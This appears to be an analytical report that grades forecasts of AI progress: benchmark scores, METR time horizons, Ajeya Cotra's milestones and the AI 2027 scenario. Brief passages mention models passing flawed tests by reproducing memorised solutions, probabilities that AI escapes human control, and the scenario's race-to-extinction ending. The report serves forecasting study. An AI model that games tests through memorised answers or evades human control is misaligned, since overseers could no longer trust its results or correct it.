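The respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Of the few who explained their reasoning, some called the tasks hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that excels at hacking competitions would invite scrutiny. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went on to solve 32 of the 39 tasks on which the company tested it.

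Respondents also started from the wrong baseline. AI Digest had told them that the record was 35%, not knowing that OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45% in a test by the US government's AI Safety Institute. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

The forecasters' prediction for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. They had argued that coding suits reasoning models, that developers train specifically to do well on this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds all these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%.

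The starting figure may explain some of this miss as well. Several weeks into the survey, AI Digest raised the reference score from 55% to o3's reported 71.7%. It later rejected that score because, by its account, o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. It put the record at the end of December at 62%, so anyone who extrapolated from 71.7% started almost ten points too high. On both benchmarks, the forecast was wrong in the same direction as the starting figure.

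Much of the accuracy of the survey's FrontierMath forecast, which looks like its best result, was luck. The combined median of 40% was close to the eventual year-end score of 40.7% because it mixed two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Before o3, no model had solved more than 2% of the problems, and the respondents who answered then expected a year-end score about 30 points too low. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored 24%, more than the earlier respondents' median for the whole of 2025, and those who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project, which worked with AI Digest on the survey, 138 of the forecasters it ranked had answered before o3 and 275 after it.

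Even o3's 24% was an imperfect starting point because it came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, which produced the year-end figure, measured o3 at no more than 18.7%.

Cotra registered her forecasts on December 13, about a week before the o3 announcement. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still finished third, which suggests that the other respondents' errors varied more than the medians show.

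### Short and long timelines

People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later, but a year of results did not favor either group. On the AI research benchmarks, the group with later dates had a mean score of +0.059 and the group with earlier dates −0.014, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

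One reason is that the two camps may agree about benchmarks. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because they think high scores are weak evidence that a machine can replace a worker, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle whether they're right.

### OpenAI's risk levels and public concern

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would. Both ratings rose within months. The respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and a 40% chance that the persuasion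 rating would.

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical risks differently and doesn't cover persuasion, so the persuasion question has no answer. AI Digest at first expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous too, but the final ruling was yes. Epoch AI names GPT-5.2 as a model that seems to have met the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

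Whether the forecasts look skillful depends on that ruling. With the weapons question included, the median probabilities on the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without it, the score is 0.14. Many respondents had commented that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right but overlooked that a model could also reach the high rating by helping a novice with a known threat.

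Public concern rose more slowly than the respondents expected. Gallup regularly polls Americans on the country's most important problem, and at the end of 2024 around 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The forecast's error factor was 0.31. A forecast of no change would have been much closer, with an error factor of about 1.5. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about safety to push the figure above 5%. The respondents underestimated the companies' revenue, which was almost twice their median forecast.

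### Ceilings and contamination

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can stop being useful before any model scores 100%. In each problem, a model must fix a fault in a real program, and automatic tests check the repair. If a test checks for something that the problem description doesn't mention, a correct repair can fail. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the practical ceiling between 90% and 95%. It also found that the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. A year-end forecast of 88% therefore assumed that a single model would solve about as many problems as all those models had solved between them.

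AI 2027 overestimated progress on the same benchmark. It forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project found that the best actual score was 74.5%, and called the progress surprisingly slow.

Contamination is the opposite problem, in which a model scores too well because its training data included test problems or their solutions. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose correct repairs are also public, and developers train models on vast amounts of public code. A model may therefore reproduce a repair from its training data instead of working it out. It may even pass an unfair test that would reject a good independent solution, by reproducing the exact solution the test was written for.

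According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If faulty tests were more common than the earlier estimates suggested, they may partly explain why scores stalled near 80% in 2025. A further rise would be hard to interpret, since it could come from better programming or from better recall of problems seen in training.

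The 2025 forecast of 88% was reasonable and missed by only 8%, but neither the forecast nor the outcome measures exactly how much better models became at repairing software.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on January 25. The new questions include ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have bet on the same questions. Their odds show what a group of interested people expected, but they aren't the survey's medians.

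The table compares several forecasts for the end of 2026 with the best scores reported by early December. Those scores could still rise in the last few weeks of the year.

| Benchmark | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% (September) |
| FrontierMath | Ajeya Cotra, start of 2026 | about 80% | 94% (September) |
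| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert on a panel, late 2025 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Ajeya Cotra, start of 2026 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Manifold traders | about 172 | 174 (November) |
| Remote Labor Index | Manifold traders, early 2026 | about 30% | 41.3% (November) |

Every forecast in the table was too low, some by much more than others. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, was part of an expert panel and was more optimistic than most of its other members. The record score passed his forecast for the end of 2026 before the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old and new trends. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from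 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The second point matters for how to extend a trend. Scores on a hard benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. If p is the share of problems that a model solves, a forecaster can allow for this shape by working with the odds,

odds = p / (1 − p),

and assuming that they grow by the same factor every year.

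On FrontierMath, the trend forecast for the end of 2026 depends almost entirely on the starting score. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. The odds had grown 2.2-fold since o3 scored 24% in December 2024, and the same growth again gives 60%. They had grown 34-fold since the 2% record of a few weeks earlier, which gives 96%. The actual score was 94% by September 2026. A trend forecast for a young benchmark can thus be badly wrong or almost perfect depending on one announcement, which makes it a poor standard for judging forecasters' skill. Cotra's forecast of 80% looks close by comparison, though she expected one problem in five to remain unsolved and the best model failed on about one in seventeen.

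Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between November 20 and December 20, 2025, and the experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached the 2030 forecast of 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

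A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% amounted to about two of the 15.

The Epoch Capabilities Index was easier to forecast because it combines dozens of benchmarks and has no ceiling. At the start of the year the record was 154 and the index had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's forecast of 169 was close to the trend. The gain is a better measure here than an error factor because the index has no natural zero. She expected a gain of 15 points, and the record has risen by 20. Some of the difference may come from changes to the index, such as added benchmarks. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median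 of about 172. They probably date from early in the year, since traders still gave a small chance to a final score below 155.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index shows how far a score can move in about a year. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%.

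The score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. In October 2025, someone who looked only at the agents' successes might have called them useless for this work. Even a forecast that the score would double twice in a year would have been only 10%.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* did much better. Early in 2026, their odds implied a median of about 30% for the end of the year, which gives an error factor of 1.4. They gave an 11% chance to a score between 40% and 50%, and 22% to anything higher. The best score so far is above their median but well within the range they considered possible.

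As with Minerva in 2022, the result depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's comparison lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. If either had been the best model at the deadline, the traders' median would have been too high by a factor of 1.4 instead of too low. The 41.3% score also may not settle the bet, because the market's rules require official figures from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the organizations behind the index, and limit the AI's computing power to what the human's wages would buy.

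## Task length and milestones: forecasts for 2026 that were overtaken early

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, called its time horizon. This measure is meant to avoid two problems with benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100% and don't show how large a job a model can handle. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so they look easy to extrapolate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

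### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, all with results that a program can check. About four people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

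Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's length for a human, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p equals 0.5, where log₂ t = α/β. The 80% horizon, where p equals 0.8, is always shorter. If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, the model would succeed in 80% of attempts at tasks of about 58 minutes and in 20% of attempts at tasks of about 24 hours.

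The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works unaided. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

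### One starting point, several slopes

At the start of 2026 the longest published horizon belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. METR put it at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours. The end of 2026 was 13.2 months after the release, so with a doubling time of d months the trend forecast is

4.82 × 2^(13.2/d) hours.

| Doubling time (months) | Origin | Yearly multiple | Forecast for end of 2026 |
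|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | METR's fit to models from 2019 to 2025 | 3.3 | 18 hours |
| 4 | The recent pace as news reports usually give it | 8 | 47 hours |
| 3.6 | METR's fit to models since 2024, old tasks | 10 | 61 hours |
| 2.9 | METR's fit to models since 2024, revised tasks | 17 | 112 hours |

The choice of slope changes the forecast by a factor of six, and all four slopes come from METR's data or from reports about it. In its first paper, in March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of seven months as its main result. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but based this on only six models.

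METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on January 29, 2026, described a larger set of tasks and reported the fastest slope. Costa's comparison of the two versions showed that some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, which widened the range of estimates. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the earlier ones. It also revised its estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, which raises every forecast in the table by 11%.

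Even forecasters who accepted the faster trend had a reason not to extend it through the whole year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online article about the revision, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute.

### What forecasters expected

About a dozen METR employees answered an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest published 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between the two gives a median of about 22 hours. Reaching that would take three doublings in thirteen months. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable number to report, because it had few tasks longer than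 eight hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey for 2025, published her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence on January 14. Her median for task length was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because the recent pace might be faster. Her median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months. Benjamin Todd had made a similar compromise between an old and a new trend in his FrontierMath forecast, which was too low.

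Cotra withdrew the forecast within two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, already half of what she had expected for December. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence, and she found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

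A larger group made a similar error in the spring. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, and its organizers also put the questions to members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

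The experts' median is almost exactly the 3.4 hours that a seven-month doubling time gives from the survey's opening date (1.5 × 2^(8.4/7)), though the panelists may have reached it by other reasoning. That doubling time had looked out of date since January. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours.

Their longer-range forecasts were even lower. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Even the seven-month trend would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

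LEAP's members were revising their views upward, but slowly. The panel also rates AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where credit cards count as 7 and electricity as 8. In the nine months before the May survey, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The November update

METR extended its chart on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evidence, from tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The added tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work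 week.

If a work week means 40 hours at 50% success, the forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast of the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | Hours | Error factor so far |
|---|---|---|
| No change from Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Seven-month trend | 18 | 2.2 |
| METR staff, late 2025 (implied median) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 1.7 |
| Four-month trend | 47 | 0.85 |
| 3.6-month trend | 61 | 0.66 |
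| Cotra, revised guess | over 100 | under 0.4 |

Cotra's first forecast was too low, and so far her correction looks too high by a larger factor. The outcome is close to her original 80th percentile, but it may still rise because GPT-6 Astra dates from September and stronger models have appeared since. In mid-September the 3.6-month trend had reached only about 31 hours, so GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of it.

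The METR employees' two probabilities have a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both questions. This assumes that the new chart counts as comparable to the old one, which they had doubted.

The results were weaker where a task required judgment. In one test, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

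Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. A developer can reward a model automatically when its program runs or its proof checks, but nobody can score a new research direction until much later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that doesn't let models use external tools, but it had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out. The speed-up that made the 2026 forecasts too low may therefore be narrower than it appears on the chart.

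*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 1, Naam infers 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

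The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The 26.7 hours is an inference from another index, not a METR measurement. Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. But the direction of the gap is credible, since METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Reading "a work week" as a forecast of what companies would delegate to AI in late 2026 would have been far too optimistic.

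### How sturdy the measure is

The time horizon of any one model is very uncertain. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 has an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Extending the four-month doubling trend from each end of that interval gives a horizon of 28 to 120 hours at the end of 2026, so the starting value matters nearly as much as the slope.

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had actual human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the chart then did not change until November. METR's staff had foreseen roughly this difficulty.

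*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR treats each time as exact, though it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, or more than four months of progress at the recent pace. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

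The growth rate is more reliable because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. If all the human times are twice what they should be, Opus 4.5's horizon is really 2.4 hours and a measured horizon of 40 hours is really 20, but the ratio between them is the same. A forecast that the horizon will grow eightfold is therefore easier to test than a forecast that it will reach 40 hours. The error doesn't cancel out if it depends on the length of the task. For example, METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

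Nguyen and Fithian found an error of this second kind. In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, fitted it to 26 models, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task is only slightly harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on the chart.

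The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons fall in the flat region. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each model without using human task times, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but be less accurate about task length in hours.

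They see no reason why the line should stay straight for tasks beyond about 30 hours, which is where forecasts for 2027 will fall. Cotra expects it to bend upward. Most month-long jobs consist of smaller pieces that different people could do at once, so an agent that reliably manages 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. The horizon, measured in the hours of one person working alone, could then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

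Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such charts. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or slowing down, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving in general, but a less serious one for a one-year forecast of a particular published number, which only requires the publisher to keep measuring in the same way.

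### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that Anthropic let it examine. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, to AI doing part of the research.

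The published measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph without METR's trend lines and offered another reading. The scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters to a forecaster, since a jump doesn't repeat itself every year, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to the total.

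Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into gains from more training compute and gains from better methods. If better methods normally supply half of progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they normally supply two-thirds, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers available for experiments don't change, the pace of improvement in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

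This calculation gives Cotra a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, although people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

METR's time horizons don't obviously show a doubling of pace. The 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026 is the same as METR's earlier fit to models since 2024 on the old tasks. This is compatible with a doubling of pace, because the chart covers public models from several companies, and a line fitted to several years responds slowly to a change in the last year.

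Epoch's public index shows an intermediate result. It works somewhat like Nguyen and Fithian's ability score, estimating benchmark difficulty and model ability together without converting the result into hours. The index has risen 20 points so far in 2026, which is 1.3 to 1.4 times the earlier yearly rate.

A single index can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index and 164 on a software engineering version, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap between the two skills equals about five months of average progress.

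If progress did speed up in late 2025, any trend forecast made that winter was bound to be too low, because its growth rate came from the slower period before. Forecasters who relied on the shortest recent stretch of data would have come closest on time horizons. The same method would have overestimated growth in training compute, where the record grew tenfold in 2025 and has only about doubled in 2026.

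### Cotra's ten milestones

Time horizons and capability indexes both favor tasks that a program can grade. Cotra's January forecasts also included ten tasks that an AI might do by the end of 2026, two in each of five areas. She gave the easier task in each area about an 80% chance and the harder one about 20%. She expected AI to do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

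She reviewed them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Task | January forecast | Status on August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
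| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not done |
| Make an outstanding text game or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference | 20% | Done in spirit |

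AI had progressed fastest in mathematics. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, a year after every model had failed its hardest problem. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that a computer could check. Cotra first counted the research-paper milestone as met, until readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so the remaining doubt is about the writing.

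Progress on games was somewhat ahead of her expectations. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Slay the Spire 2 was much harder for AI agents. Those using software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

Video and logistics progressed roughly on schedule. The models seemed able to handle every part of planning a birthday party, but Cotra knew of no agent that had planned a whole one. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone publishing it, Sol thought it hadn't, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. She was more certain that no agent had planned a wedding, because a company that could automate one would have an obvious reason to say so. She blames the gap on unreliability and poor judgment, which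 METR also found in open-ended tests three months later.

The final score depends mainly on the party, the short video and the mathematics paper, which are still unsettled. Assuming the visual novel counts as done and the other harder tasks remain undone, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04 if the party and the video succeed and the paper doesn't count. It will be 0.22 if the party and the video fail and the paper counts. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% probabilities are exactly right can expect 0.16, so one year's results can't show whether Cotra's probabilities were well chosen.

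Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, a pace multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5. She was cautious about applying this to AI in general because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI systems tend to be better at those. Some people whose views she respects had also told her in January that the forecasts were too optimistic.

She had also given small probabilities to more extreme events in 2026. The largest was a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all research and development at the leading AI company, so that firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to an AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of human control. If none happens by December 31, the squared error will be only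 0.01 for the first forecast and almost zero for the last.

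## The AI 2027 scenario graded against events

Unlike Cotra's ten separate predictions, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which the events of each period lead to those of the next. It was published on April 3, 2025, with enough dated figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores that readers could check it as time passed.

### The story and its authors

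Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping chip export controls. The group drafted AI 2027 period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

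The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2025 companies advertise the first AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. AI automates much of coding in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring chips. During 2027 AI takes over programming and then research. The story then splits into two endings, a negotiated slowdown and a race that ends with everyone dead.

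The authors called the scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. Their forecasts gave 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later because delays could be much longer than any speed-up. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the other authors' medians were later still. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the authors saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. One of them used the same percentile in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum article that disputes the scenario.

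### Calculating the pace multiplier

Since the authors expected reality to be slower than their story, the useful question is how much slower. The pace multiplier answers it by comparing two lengths of time:

pace multiplier = time an event took in the scenario / time it actually took.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the multiplier is 2.5 / 6, or roughly 0.4. It ranges from 0.28 to 0.49 depending on the days chosen in June and October. Lifland later gave the official grade as 44%, which fits dates in late June and early October. A private company's valuation changes only when someone buys its shares, so a single deal a few weeks earlier would have raised the grade noticeably.

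The same arithmetic reproduces AI Futures Project's longer projections. In the scenario, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. AI Futures Project gives late 2027 to mid-2029.

One can convert a pace multiplier into an error factor. If a quantity grows by a factor of g in the scenario and events run at pace m, it actually grows by a factor of g^m. At a pace of 0.65, a predicted tenfold rise becomes a 4.5-fold rise, with an error factor of 0.45. A predicted doubling becomes a 1.57-fold rise, with an error factor of 0.78. The same pace therefore produces a larger miss for faster-growing quantities.

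AI 2027 implies a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had a median forecast of 2030, which is 57 to 69 months after publication. At a constant speed, his forecast corresponds to a multiplier of 0.33 to 0.40. A grade between 0.4 and 1 would therefore mean that AI was moving faster than Lifland had expected but slower than the scenario.

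### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65%.

| Quantity | In AI 2027 | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | METR's measurements | 1.04, or 0.66 against the published graph |
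| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising toward 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Late-2025 estimate close to the scenario's starting value | About 0.17 |
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | Mostly met, largest training run uncertain | Mostly on pace |

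The time horizon has two grades because of a mistake in a graph. AI 2027 came with a forecasting model, and METR's figures for 80% success rose at 1.04 times the speed of that model's central path. But the graph published in April 2025 contained an error and showed a steeper curve, which reaches any given horizon sooner. Measured against that curve, the same figures rose at only 0.66 times the predicted speed. After nine months, for instance, AI systems would have reached the level that the central path reaches at 9.4 months and the faulty curve at 5.9. The 1.04 is the better test of the reasoning behind the forecast, though 0.66 is a fair grade for what AI 2027 showed the public.

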